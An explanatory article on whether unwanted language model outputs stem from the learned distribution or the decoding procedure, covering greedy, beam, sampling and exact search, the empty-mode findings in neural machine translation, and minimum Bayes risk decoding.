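# Does unwanted language model behaviour come from the learned distribution or from the decoding procedure?

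## What does it mean to blame the model or the decoder?

At each point in a text, a large language model gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A separate procedure, the decoder, uses those probabilities to choose the tokens that form the answer a user reads. Some decoders always take the most probable token, some draw tokens at random according to their probabilities, and most chat systems do something in between.

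When a system returns an empty answer, a sentence that repeats without end, a stranger's phone number or working instructions for a weapon, either the model or the decoder may be at fault. The model may have given that text a high probability, or it may have given it a low one and the decoder returned it anyway. In systems that draw several answers and return the one that a separate scorer rates highest (best-of-n), the scorer may also be at fault. The repair depends on the diagnosis, since bad probabilities call for more training and a bad decoder calls for different settings. *Machine Learning Yearning* (Ng, 2022), a practical guide for engineers, describes researchers who choose more or less at random which of the two to work on and may waste their effort.

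### How a model scores a whole text

Write $x$ for the input and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the tokens of an output. The probability of the whole output is the product of its next-token probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token given the input and everything already written. This factorisation is the chain rule of probability, and it is exact. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.96 and the second, given the first, has probability 1/48, the whole answer has probability 0.96 × 1/48 = 0.02. The probabilities of all possible outputs together make up the learned distribution for that input. For a chat model, these are the probabilities after all training, including any training to refuse.

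The formula assigns probabilities to outputs but does not select one. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore warns against the phrase "predict the next best word", because the model's output is the entire set of probabilities and selecting a word from it is a separate decision problem. A decoder also cannot list every output and take the best. Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, point out that with a vocabulary of 32,000 there are more possible texts of up to 20 words than atoms in the observable universe.

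### The basic decoders

The mode is the single most probable complete output, and maximum a posteriori (MAP) decoding is any method that aims to return it. Greedy decoding is the crudest version. It takes the most probable next token at every step, $y_t = \arg\max_v p(v \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $y_{<t}$ is the tokens so far, and never revises earlier choices. Beam search keeps the $K$ best partial outputs instead of one. At each step it extends them all by every possible token, scores the results by their total probability and keeps the best $K$. Finished outputs stay in the pool and are ranked with the rest.

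Both methods can miss the mode, because the most probable first token may lead only to fairly improbable continuations. *Language Model Decoding as Likelihood-Utility Alignment* (Josifoski, Peyrard and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a hypothetical model, trained before Joe Biden became president, that is asked for the shortest name of a US president. Greedy decoding returns "James", because "Ja" is the most probable first token. Beam search finds "John", which is the most probable output. The right answer is "Joe", but better searching will never find it, because the model gives it a very low probability.

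Unlike decoders that look for the mode, ancestral sampling draws each token at random with exactly the probability the model gives it, $y_t \sim p(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$. By the chain rule, it then produces each complete text with exactly that text's probability in the learned distribution, which is why Aboulalaâ calls it the correct choice for studying that distribution. It is a weaker choice for writing answers, because even a small chance of an implausible token at each step becomes a large one over a long text. In Aboulalaâ's illustration, implausible tokens together hold 3% of the probability at each step. A text of 500 tokens is then almost certain to contain at least one of them, and the model conditions every later token on it.

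The usual remedies reshape each next-token distribution before a token is sampled. Temperature, written $\tau$, replaces each probability $p(v)$ with a value proportional to $p(v)^{1/\tau}$. Values of $\tau$ below 1 sharpen the distribution and values above 1 flatten it. A temperature of 1 gives ancestral sampling. As the temperature approaches 0, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which is why greedy decoding is also called "temperature 0".

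Truncation sampling removes tokens instead. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities sum to at least $p$ and rescales in the same way. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* because a fixed $k$ suits some contexts and not others. Top-p may keep a single token when one continuation is nearly certain and hundreds when many are plausible. According to Aboulalaâ, top-p is now the default in deployed chat systems, which have largely dropped beam search. Wiher, Meister and Cotterell, in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators*, note that beam search does remarkably well in translation but tends to produce incoherent and repetitive stories.

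Every one of these methods except plain ancestral sampling replaces the learned distribution with a new one. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (Welleck, Bertsch and colleagues, 2024), a survey of decoding methods, therefore uses separate names for the distribution that the model defines and the distribution of its outputs. The distinction matters for guarantees. For example, *BEAVER* (2025) presents a verifier whose bounds on output probabilities hold for the distribution that the decoding settings produce, provided the settings stay the same throughout. The distinction also applies to methods that write several tokens at once. *Generation Order and Parallel Decoding in Masked Diffusion Models* (2026) observes that one trained model can yield different output distributions under different decoding procedures. A claim such as "this model leaks data in 1% of answers" is therefore incomplete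 unless it specifies the decoder.

### Search error and model error

For decoders that look for the mode, translation researchers have long distinguished search errors from model errors. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, defines a search error as the decoder's failure to find the output that the model scores highest. A model error occurs when the model assigns a higher probability to a worse output than to a better one. In the example above, "John" is a model error, and "James" adds a search error.

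Search errors are hard to prove. *Fast and optimal decoding for machine translation* (Germann, Jahr and colleagues, 2004) observes that the only way to show that a decoder missed the best-scoring output is to find an output that scores higher than the decoder's, and the space of possible outputs is too large to search completely.

The classic test gets round this by asking for less. It needs one answer that is better than the answer returned, for instance a human transcript. In Ng's version a speaker says "I love machine learning" and the recogniser returns "I love robots". The engineer computes the model's score for both sentences:

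- If the correct sentence scores higher, the model ranked the two properly and the search failed to find the better one. This is a search error.
- If the correct sentence scores the same or lower, the ranking itself is at fault. This is a model error.

The engineer then repeats the comparison for every mistake in a test set. If 95% are model errors, even a perfect search could remove only about 5% of the mistakes.

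The test often shows that most mistakes are model errors, even though beam search is simple compared with the networks it searches. *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models* (2021) applied the test to a model that solves symbolic mathematics problems and found that in 91.6% of the failures the correct solution scored below beam search's top answer, so a perfect search would not have fixed them. In speech recognition, *Reproducing and Dissecting Denoising Language Models for Speech Recognition* (2025) reports search errors of at most 1% and far more model errors.

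The test behind such figures does not count every search error, as the speech paper notes in a footnote. It compares the returned sentence only with the correct one. If a third sentence, also wrong, scores higher than both, the decoder has failed to find it, and the test does not detect that failure. The low count is therefore a lower bound.

Counting every search error requires an exact decoder, one that always finds the model's best-scoring output. Germann and colleagues built one for a pre-neural translation model and compared it with a fast approximate decoder on 101 eight-word sentences. The approximate decoder missed the best-scoring translation 43 times. Human evaluation found faults in 75 of its translations and 76 of the exact decoder's, so eliminating search errors did not reduce the number of faulty translations.

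Their classification of the outcomes includes two useful terms. A pure model error occurs when the decoder finds the best-scoring output and that output is bad. A fortuitous search error occurs when the best-scoring output is bad but the decoder misses it and returns a good one. Of the 43 cases where the decoder missed the best-scoring output, five were fortuitous search errors. In another 33, both the best-scoring translation and the returned one were faulty, so neither the model nor the decoder was solely at fault.

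### A worked example

Suppose a query has 49 possible outputs. One is bad, and it is a single token with probability 4%. The other 48 are good, and each is two tokens long. They share the same first token, which has probability 96%, and differ in the second, which is equally likely to be any of 48 tokens, so each good output has probability 2%. The mode, or most likely output, is the bad one, even though the good outputs together have 96% of the probability.

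| Decoder | What happens | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | At the first token, 96% beats 4% | 0% |
| Beam search, $K = 2$ | Both first tokens survive; then the finished bad output at 4% beats every good one at 2% | 100% |
| Exact search | No output has a higher probability than 4% | 100% |
| Ancestral sampling | The bad token comes up with its own probability | 4% |
| Temperature 0.5 | $0.04^2 / (0.04^2 + 0.96^2)$ | 0.17% |
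| Top-p, $p = 0.95$ | The shared first token alone reaches 95%, and the bad token drops out | 0% |

The probabilities are the same in every row, but the share of bad answers ranges from none to all. Greedy decoding gives a good answer only because it misses the mode, the most probable output, so its success is a fortuitous search error. Widening the beam from one to two finds the mode, which is a worse answer, and exact search confirms that it is the mode. Both of those bad answers are therefore pure model errors. The numbers are artificial, but Stahlberg and Byrne found real translation models whose most probable output was often an empty sentence.

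The result in the temperature row depends on temperature acting on one token at a time. The bad output begins with a less likely token, so lowering the temperature reduces its share. Sharpening the probabilities of whole outputs, which yields the power distribution, would instead raise that share.

### Why sampling needs a different comparison

Ng states that the classic test requires a decoder that searches, by some approximate method, for the highest-scoring output. A sampler does not search for that output. In the example, the formal definition of a search error would count 96% of ancestral samples as errors because they score below the mode, even though all of them are good answers. It would count the remaining 4%, which are the bad answers, as successful searches. The labels are even less informative for texts of realistic length, because almost any draw has a more probable alternative.

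Eikema and Aziz (2020) conclude in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?* that anyone who wants to criticise a model as a distribution should look for patterns in its samples. Ancestral sampling gives an unbiased picture of the learned distribution because it doesn't search for an output or apply a rule for choosing a good one. The mode can give a misleading picture. For example, a translation model whose mode is very short may still get the average length of its translations right.

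For unwanted behaviour, this means comparing frequencies instead of scores. The first step is to draw many answers to a fixed query by ancestral sampling and count how many show the behaviour. This estimates the per-query risk under the learned distribution, which is the probability that one sampled answer shows the behaviour. The second step is to repeat the count with the decoder in actual use. If the two rates agree, the behaviour was in the learned distribution and the decoder passed it on. If the second rate is higher, the decoder has amplified the behaviour, as beam search does in the table when it raises the rate from 4% to 100%. If the second rate is lower, the decoder is suppressing the behaviour. Top-p sampling brings the rate to zero in the example, but the 4% is still in the model and returns if the truncation is switched off.

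The comparison also requires less access than the classic test, which needs the model's probabilities. Welleck and colleagues note that commercial interfaces increasingly withhold these. Counting requires only enough samples drawn at temperature 1 without truncation. In the example, a tester who draws 25 answers has a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong ($0.96^{25}$). With 100 answers, that chance falls to 1.7% ($0.96^{100}$). A tester who checks only the greedy answer will never see the problem, however many times they repeat the query.

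Neither method shows that the 4% is a mistake in the ordinary sense. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, argue that contaminated training data can produce a bad mode even without any modelling error. If 4% of the training answers to this query were the same junk token and the rest were 48 equally common good answers, a model that learned its data perfectly would reproduce every row of the table. The translation researchers' "model error" would still apply to it, because the term describes how the model ranks two outputs, not whether its probabilities match the data.

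## What did exact search find in translation models?

Between 2017 and 2019, machine translation researchers found that errors in their decoders were hiding a serious fault in their models. The first sign was that translations got worse when the decoder searched more thoroughly.

### Wider beams gave worse translations

*Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (Yang, Huang and Ma, 2018) contrasts neural translation systems with the older ones they replaced. The older systems assembled sentences from tables of phrase pairs and used beams of 100 to 500 partial translations, and wider beams generally gave better results. Most neural systems used beams of 5 or fewer, because wider ones tended to make translations worse. *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn and Knowles, 2017) had documented the problem in eight language pairs. For almost every pair, quality rose to a peak as the beam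 widened and then fell. The best width ranged from 4 for Czech-to-English to about 30 for English-to-Romanian.

They measured quality with BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that rewards a translation for sharing short word sequences with a human reference translation. It includes a penalty for brevity, which matters for everything that follows:

$$\text{BLEU} = 100 \cdot \min(1, e^{1 - 1/r}) \cdot (p_1 p_2 p_3 p_4)^{1/4}$$

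Here $p_n$ is the share of the output's $n$-word sequences that also occur in the reference, and $r$ is the output's length divided by the reference's length. There is no penalty when the output is as long as the reference, but an output half that length has its score reduced to 37% of what it would otherwise be.

Koehn and Knowles traced most of the loss in quality to short output, and Yang and colleagues explained how a wide beam produces it. A wider beam keeps more candidates, so a finished sentence appears among them earlier. The search then picks the finished candidate with the highest total probability, which is usually a short one because every further token multiplies the probability by a number below 1.

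Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, widened the beam from 10 to 1,000 in a Russian-English system, and BLEU fell from 24.9 to 3.7. The output shrank from 90% of the reference length to 31%, and 37.3% of the translations were empty. One of their examples shows how a narrow beam avoids empty translations. The empty translation ranked 622nd at the first step, so a beam of ordinary width dropped it. By the third step the correct translation had become less probable than the empty one, but the empty one was no longer in the beam.

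Murray and Chiang inferred that the most probable translation of such sentences was empty. Beam search could not prove this, and the evidence at the time suggested that decoders seldom missed the best-scoring output. In *Analyzing Neural MT Search and Model Performance*, Niehues, Cho and colleagues (2017) had compared the 50 best translations from a single model with the 50 best from an ensemble, a combination of several saved versions of the model. They looked for cases where the single model scored something in the ensemble's list higher than anything in its own. On telephone conversations, this happened for 2.5% of the chosen translations, and they concluded that existing search algorithms were sufficient.

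Their test would miss any output that beam search always drops early, such as an empty one, because both lists came from beam search.

### How the exact search works

Stahlberg and Byrne settled the question with an exact decoder, which rules out most outputs without looking at them. It works as follows:

1. Run ordinary beam search and note the probability of the translation it returns. Call this number $\gamma$. The mode is at least as probable as any other output, so $\gamma$ is a lower bound on the mode's probability.
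2. Build translations token by token, depth first, which means following one beginning as far as it is worth going before returning to try another. At each position, try the end-of-sentence token first.
3. After each new token, compare the probability of the partial translation with $\gamma$. If it has fallen below $\gamma$, abandon it along with every text that begins that way.
4. If a complete translation turns out to be more probable than $\gamma$, store it and raise $\gamma$ to its probability.
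5. When no beginning remains to extend, the best complete translation found is the mode.

The guarantee depends on the third step. The model never gives a token a probability of exactly 1, so each added token lowers the probability of the text. If a beginning has fallen below $\gamma$, every complete translation that starts with it is also below $\gamma$, so none of them can be the mode. The order in which the search tries tokens affects its running time but not its answer. Trying the end token first helps because choosing it at the first position produces the empty translation. The search can then use the empty translation's probability from the start to discard every beginning that falls below it.

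The artificial example with 49 outputs illustrates the procedure. Greedy decoding, which is beam search with a width of 1, returns a good answer with probability 2%, so $\gamma$ starts at 2%. The search then finds the bad one-token answer, which has probability 4%, and raises $\gamma$ to 4%. The other first token has probability 96%, so the search continues from it, but each of its 48 continuations gives an output with probability 2%, which is below $\gamma$. The search has then ruled out every other output, so the bad answer is certainly the mode.

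This method is suitable for analysis but too slow for routine translation. In *Digging Errors in NMT*, Yan, Meng and colleagues (2021) found that it took 8,064 seconds on 100 sentences, compared with 453 for beam search. They also point out that in the worst case the pruning saves no time, but it saved enough for Stahlberg and Byrne to find the mode for every sentence in their test set.

### Half of the most probable translations were empty

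The model translated a test set of 2,169 English news sentences into German. It was a standard "base"-size Transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies today's chat systems.

| Decoder | BLEU | Search errors | Empty outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0.0% |
| Beam search, $K = 10$ | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0.0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.0% | 51.8% |

Exact search showed that for more than half of the sentences, the model's most probable German translation was empty, containing only the end-of-sentence token. Beam search missed the most probable translation for most sentences, and its output was far better as a result. Widening the beam to 100 made decoding ten times slower and still missed the most probable translation for 53.62% of sentences.

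Beam search looks better at finding the mode than the headline figure suggests if the errors in the table are split by whether the mode was empty. Beam search never returned an empty translation, so the 51.8% of sentences with an empty mode all count as search errors. In another 5.9% of the test set, the mode was a real text and beam search missed it, which is about one in eight of the sentences with a non-empty mode. Stahlberg and Byrne call these remaining errors numerous, which may be true for long sentences. Over the whole test set, though, a beam of 10 usually found the mode unless the mode was empty.

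Exact search had a low BLEU score mostly because its output was missing text. The paper lists a length ratio of 0.06, which cannot be right, because the brevity penalty at that length would reduce any score to almost zero. The 0.06 is more likely the penalty itself. In that case, the output was about a quarter as long as the references and scored around 35 before the penalty, no worse than beam search.

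Other network designs had the same fault to different degrees. The mode was empty for 47.7% of sentences in an older recurrent network (one that reads text a token at a time) and for 41.2% in a convolutional one. A larger Transformer, which Cambridge had tuned for a 2018 translation competition, had the best BLEU score, 31.7, and the lowest rate of empty modes, 25.8%. But a higher BLEU score did not always go with fewer empty modes, since the base Transformer scored above the recurrent network and had more of them.

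Sentence length made a large difference, and the mode was almost always empty for source sentences of more than 40 tokens. Murray and Chiang's results fit this pattern. Their beam of 1,000 lost less than 2 BLEU points on sentences of up to ten words, compared with more than 20 on the full test set.

### What happened when the search had to respect length

To rule out empty translations, Stahlberg and Byrne required every translation to be more than a quarter as long as its source. Many of the most probable translations under this constraint were still short, at 0.3 to 0.5 times the source length. The model thus favoured short texts in general, and the empty translation was the extreme case. *Neural Machine Translation* reports a milder case. For "Her husband is a former Tory councillor", a model gave a higher probability to a German sentence that leaves out the party than to the complete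 translation. Greedy decoding returned the complete one because, at the point where the shorter sentence ends, the next word was more probable than a full stop.

Stahlberg and Byrne next fixed the length of the translation. These searches were slower, since the bounds were lower and pruned less, and the researchers gave up on any sentence that took more than a day. The results therefore cover only 48.3% of the test set and are not comparable with those in the table above. Beam search scored 37.0 on these sentences. Exact search also scored 37.0 when it had to match the length of beam search's translation, so finding the most probable text of that length neither lowered nor raised the score. With the length of the human reference, exact search scored 37.9.

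In real use nobody knows the right length in advance. The usual remedy is length normalisation, which ranks outputs by their average log-probability per token instead of the total:

$$s(y) = \frac{\log p(y \mid x)}{|y|}$$

Averaging log-probability over tokens can reverse a ranking, as an example from Yan and colleagues shows. For one English sentence, the empty translation had a total log-probability of −9.04 and the best real translation had −10.13, so the empty one ranked higher. The real translation has at least 15 tokens, counting the end token, so its average is at least about −0.68. The empty translation has only the end token, so its average is still −9.04 and it scores much lower than the real one.

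Normalisation breaks the pruning rule, because a longer text can have a better average log-probability than its own beginning. Stahlberg and Byrne avoided this problem by searching each length separately. Dividing by length does not change the ranking of texts of equal length, so the rule holds within each search. They started each search with a bound equal to the total log-probability that a text of that length would need to match the average of beam search's translation.

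| Decoder | BLEU, total score | Length ratio | BLEU, normalised score | Length ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search, $K = 10$ | 37.0 | 1.00 | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Beam search, $K = 30$ | 36.7 | 0.98 | 36.3 | 1.04 |
| Exact search | 27.2 | 0.74 | 36.4 | 1.03 |

With the normalised score, exact search recovered most of the lost quality, but it remained 0.6 points below the best result in the table, which came from beam search with the unnormalised score. Stahlberg and Byrne took this as a sign that normalisation corrects the length of translations without fixing the underlying model. The gap is small, though, and normalised beam search is about as far below the best result, so search errors cannot explain it.

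### Did good translation depend on search errors?

Stahlberg and Byrne concluded that neural translation needed "just the right amount of beam search errors", and called this highly unsatisfactory. Their results support that conclusion for decoders that rank outputs by total probability. BLEU on this test set peaked at a beam of 10. Greedy decoding made more search errors and scored slightly lower, while exact search made none and scored close to zero.

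A narrow beam helps because of which outputs it misses, not how often it misses the mode. A decoder that returned random words would miss the mode every time, and its translations would be useless. A narrow beam drops outputs that begin with a very improbable token, and an end-of-sentence token is usually very improbable in first position, so the beam usually drops the empty translation.

If that is the reason, a score that explicitly penalises the same outputs should make search errors unnecessary. Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, tested this. At each step they measured the difference in log-probability between the most probable token and the chosen one. They then subtracted the sum of the squared differences, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$, from the text's total log-probability. Exact search on this score returns the ordinary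 mode when $\lambda = 0$ and the greedy output as $\lambda$ grows without limit. At intermediate values, it came close to the BLEU of the best beam search, without search errors under the new score. They connect this result to the psycholinguistic hypothesis that speakers prefer to spread information evenly over a sentence.

Their beam search results agree. On 1,000 English-French sentences, widening the beam from 5 to 500 cut BLEU from 36.42 to 14.66 under the plain score, but by less than one point with length normalisation or their own penalties. Murray and Chiang had obtained a similar result with a simpler correction, a fixed bonus for every word. With the bonus, their Russian-English system scored 26.5 at a beam of 10 and 25.7 at a beam of 1,000. Without it, the score at a beam of 1,000 was 3.7. Yang and colleagues used corrections based on a prediction of the right length, and quality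 continued to rise as the beam grew from about 15 to about 40.

So good translation depended on not returning the output with the highest total probability, which a decoder can avoid through search errors or by design. The corrections don't show that the models are sound, because each one replaces the model's own ranking with another. For this reason, Murray and Chiang argue that a length correction belongs to the model and not to the search. Their bonus also had to be retuned for every system and beam width. In the Russian-English system, its best value fell from 0.716 at a beam width of 10 to 0.562 at 1,000.

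In practice most developers kept their beams narrow, which *Neural Machine Translation* likens to fighting fire with fire. The habit has lasted. Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, tried no beam wider than 7, partly because of Koehn and Knowles's results. Wider beams do not affect all newer systems in the same way. In *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024), they still lowered a multilingual model's BLEU, but the loss was associated with translations into the wrong language. In *Salute the Classic* (2024), they raised BLEU for a translation system built on a large language model and barely changed a measure of meaning.

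### What the mode leaves open

Exact search finds one output per sentence and proves that the model ranked it above every other. When that output is empty, the model has ranked it above every good translation, which is a model error in the strict sense. Beam search had hidden these errors from anyone who looked only at finished translations.

An empty translation can be a model's most probable output and still be very unlikely. In Yan and colleagues' example, the mode is empty and has a log-probability of −9.04, so ancestral sampling would return it about once in 8,400 samples. The next eight outputs on their list are all German text, mostly recognisable translations that differ by a word or two, though two are cut short. Together those eight are more probable than the empty one, but all nine hold only about 0.03% of the probability. The rest is spread over an enormous number of texts that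 the search never had to examine.

Yan and colleagues imagine two models that both give the empty translation the highest probability. One model's next most probable outputs are all good translations and the other's are all bad, yet the two would score the same on a test of the most probable output alone. They therefore extended exact search to return the ten most probable outputs, and compared the model's ranking of those ten with a ranking by COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality. In the Transformers they tested, the model's order was about as good as a random one. When they instead drew 200 random samples per sentence, the model ranked them clearly better than chance. They suggest that the models could separate good translations from bad ones in broad terms, but not among the few most probable outputs.

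A low rate of empty modes does not show that a model is good either. One of their models, trained partly on machine-generated translations, had an empty mode for only 0.93% of sentences, but its ranking of the most probable outputs was still far from perfect. The mode is therefore a weak guide to the rest of the distribution, whether or not it is empty, and Eikema and Aziz made this the central point of their reply.

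## Does a bad most-probable output mean a bad model?

Many researchers took empty and shortened translations as evidence of a fault in neural translation models or in their training. Eikema and Aziz disputed this because most of the evidence came from decoders that search for the mode, the most probable translation, so it could equally be evidence against returning the mode. Returning the mode is a decision rule, a rule for picking one output from a distribution, and they argue that earlier work had treated it as the obvious rule without saying so.

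Returning the most probable output, the mode, works well when one answer holds most of the probability, as when a classifier assigns 95% probability to a photograph showing a cat. But a sentence has many acceptable translations, often differing by a word or two, and a model must divide its probability among them, so the most probable one may hold only a tiny share. The standard training method, maximum likelihood, does not prevent this. It adjusts the model to make the human translations in its training data as probable as possible overall. Müller and Sennrich (2021) point out in *Understanding the Properties of Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding in Neural Machine Translation* that this does not force the mode to be a good summary of the distribution.

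### Why the most probable sequence can be untypical

Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. The most probable sequence of 100 flips is all heads, because heads is more likely on every flip. Its probability is $0.6^{100}$, or about 7 in $10^{23}$, so in practice nobody will ever see it. Any particular sequence of 60 heads and 40 tails is about 11 million times less probable, but there are about $1.4 \times 10^{28}$ such sequences, and together they occur 8% of the time. Sequences with 50 to 70 heads account for about 97% of all results.

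Information theorists call the sequences that actually turn up the typical set. Their probability per flip is close to the coin's average, and the all-heads sequence lies outside the set because its probability per flip is too high. This is also true of a more biased coin if the sequence is long enough. Aboulalaâ makes the same argument with a coin that lands heads 90% of the time.

The probabilities in this example describe the coin perfectly, but their mode contains no tails. Anyone who looked only at the mode would conclude that the coin never lands tails. Eikema and Aziz think critics make the same mistake when they fault translation models for having short modes.

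The coin example cannot explain why a mode would be short, because all sequences of 100 flips are equally long. A short mode can arise in a process that stops with probability 5% before each word and otherwise picks one of 1,000 words at random. Its texts average 19 words, but the most probable text is the empty one, at 5%, because each one-word text has a probability of only about 0.005%. *Making the Most of your Model* (Yoshida, 2023) also moves from biased coins to sequences of varying length.

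Neither example proves that real translation models are sound. Human translators almost never leave a translation blank, so a perfect translation model would assign almost no probability to the empty output. Measuring how much probability a real model assigns to it requires drawing samples from that model.

### What a thousand samples contained

Eikema and Aziz trained models to translate between English and three other languages: German, with 5.9 million sentence pairs, and Nepali and Sinhala, with far fewer. They first compared ancestral samples with human translations and beam search outputs for held-out sentences. The samples were reasonably close to the human translations in length, while beam search outputs were usually shorter. Samples also generally matched the training data better than beam search outputs in the frequency of words and word pairs, though not always as well as the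 human translations did.

Next they drew 1,000 samples for each sentence and added up the probabilities of all the different translations among them. On held-out data, the samples covered between 16.4% and 57.8% of the total probability on average, depending on the language pair. On separate test sets, coverage fell to between 6.9% and 9.1% for German and between 0.2% and 0.9% for Nepali and Sinhala. Often all 1,000 samples were different, as they were for 86.8% of the test sentences translated from Nepali into English. The beam search output appeared among the samples for only 4.8% to 8.4% of the Nepali and Sinhala test sentences.

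The empty translation was sampled at least once for between 2.8% and 33.3% of test sentences, depending on the language pair. For those sentences, it appeared 1.2 times per thousand samples on average. Even for the worst language pair, that works out to roughly one empty translation in 2,500 samples.

These counts contradict a common reading of the exact-search results. Stahlberg and Byrne found that the empty output often ranked first, not that it held a "vast portion" of the probability, as *Mode recovery in neural autoregressive sequence modeling* (2021) states. The paper more plausibly objects that their models were trained without any empty translations, so even a small probability may be too high. In that case, the learned distribution does contain a small error, which a decoder that returns the mode can turn into an empty answer for half of all sentences.

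Low coverage does not prove that a model is good either, since a model that had learned nothing would also spread its probability across many outputs. Coverage was lowest where training data were scarce and the test sentences came from a different domain, so some of the spread reflects the model's uncertainty rather than the variety of good translations.

### Choosing the output most like the others

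If probability does not single out a translation, a decoder needs another criterion. Minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding chooses the candidate that is on average most similar to the model's other samples. Researchers had long used it in speech recognition and older translation systems. Eikema and Aziz applied it to ancestral samples:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{h} \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} u(y^{(s)}, h)$$

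Here $y^{(1)}, \dots, y^{(S)}$ are the samples, and each of them also serves as a candidate $h$. The utility $u$ measures how good $h$ would be if $y^{(s)}$ were the right translation, usually by how similar the two are. The samples are used in place of human references, which are not available during decoding. With 30 samples, the method makes 900 comparisons.

For the artificial query with 49 outputs, let the similarity $u$ of two outputs be the share of tokens they have in common. The bad output has probability 4% and shares no tokens with the others, so its expected similarity to a random sample is 0.04. Each good output has probability 2% and shares one of its two tokens with each of the other 47 good outputs, which together have probability 94%, so its expected similarity is 0.02 + 0.94 × 0.5 = 0.49. MBR therefore returns a good output, although the bad one is the mode.

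A stricter utility reverses the result. If $u$ is 1 for identical outputs and 0 for all others, the expected utilities equal the probabilities, 0.04 and 0.02, so MBR decoding selects the bad output. MAP decoding is therefore MBR decoding with a utility that gives no credit for near matches. Eikema and Aziz note that nobody evaluates translations by that standard.

An empty translation in a pool of a thousand samples is rejected for the same reason as the bad output. It is unlike the other 999, so its average similarity is close to zero whatever its rank by probability. This protection against bad outputs weakens as a bad output becomes more common, because its copies raise one another's average similarity. In the example, the bad output would be selected if its probability rose above about 34%.

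Eikema and Aziz tested the method with 30 samples per sentence. They scored translations with METEOR, which, like BLEU, compares them with human references but is also suited to single sentences. To measure how good the pool of samples was, they also used an "oracle" that picked the best of the 30 by looking at the reference.

| Test sets | Beam search | Single sample | MBR | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
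| German, both directions | 37.1 | 23.6 | 34.4 | 38.3 |
| Nepali and Sinhala, both directions | 24.3 | 21.8 | 26.0 | 28.9 |
| Average of all six directions | 28.6 | 22.4 | 28.8 | 32.0 |

The oracle scores show that the pools usually contained a translation better than beam search's. MBR's slight lead in the average is much weaker evidence. That lead came entirely from translation into Nepali and Sinhala, and beam search scored higher in the other four directions. METEOR was also both the utility and the final score, which favours MBR. Beam search reached 29.7 on models trained with label smoothing, a common technique that the main experiments left out.

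### Were the samples good enough?

Single samples scored 6.2 points below beam search on average, and 14.4 points below it from English into German. Eikema and Aziz reply that ancestral sampling is not meant for writing translations, whereas beam search has settings chosen for quality. This explains why nobody should deploy raw samples, but it does not show that the model is good. If a model had learned exactly how human translators choose among translations, a random sample would be as good as a human translation. Matching the average length and word frequencies of human translations is far easier, since even a system that paired correct translations with the wrong source sentences would match both.

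Scores based on shared words do exaggerate the gap, because they penalise correct but unusual wording. Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021), in *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, had professional translators count the errors in English-German translations. A human translation had a lower BLEU score than beam search, 31.5 against 34.3, but far fewer errors by the translators' scoring, 0.39 against 2.03. However, Freitag and colleagues also report that some of their model's samples were bad and partly or wholly unrelated to the source sentence, so the learned distribution itself contained bad translations.

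Müller and Sennrich tested whether MBR removes the faults that Eikema and Aziz had traced to beam search. They expected MBR to help when a bad translation is probable but unlike other probable translations. With up to 100 samples, MBR came close to beam search on text similar to the training data but did not generally beat it on automatic scores.

MBR decoding also kept two of beam search's biases. The first was in output length, and its direction depended on the utility. From German into French, human translations averaged 20.2 tokens and beam search outputs 19.6. MBR outputs averaged 18.0 tokens with a utility that rewards precision and 20.9 with one that rewards completeness. The second bias was a preference for common words, though it was weaker than in beam search. Rare words appear in few samples, so a translation that contains one has less in common with the other samples.

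MBR was much better at avoiding translations that are unlike the others. In one experiment, Müller and Sennrich added untranslated copies of source sentences to the training data. When about 10% of the training examples were copies, about half of beam search's translations were copies, about five times the rate in the training data. With MBR, under 10% were. MBR also produced fewer hallucinations, which are fluent translations unrelated to the source. A model trained on medical texts did better with MBR than with beam search in two of four unfamiliar domains.

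### What later work found

Wider beams had made translations worse, but more samples did not have this effect with MBR. In *Sampling-Based Approximations to Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding for Neural Machine Translation*, Eikema and Aziz (2021) raised the number of samples from 30 to 405, and quality rose steadily in all the language pairs. Müller and Sennrich had seen the same trend up to 100 samples.

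The follow-up also separated generating candidates from estimating their expected utility, where the first version had used the same samples for both. Ancestral samples were still the right choice for estimating utility, because beam search outputs and top-p samples gave biased estimates. But those two methods produced better candidates, and a pool that combined all three sources gave the best results. Searching for probable outputs was therefore useful as long as the final choice was based on something other than probability. The method was much slower than beam search, which took 194 seconds on the English-German test. Even a version that first discarded weak candidates with a fast similarity measure took 8,792 seconds, including sampling.

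The strongest result for MBR came from a better utility function. Freitag and colleagues used BLEURT, a neural network trained on human ratings of translations, to compare 1,000 samples per sentence. This reduced the error score for English-to-German translation from 2.03 with beam search to 1.57. The chosen translations were typically over a thousand times less probable under the model than those from beam search. Comparing samples with each other mattered, since two scorers that rated each sample on its own chose worse translations than beam search did.

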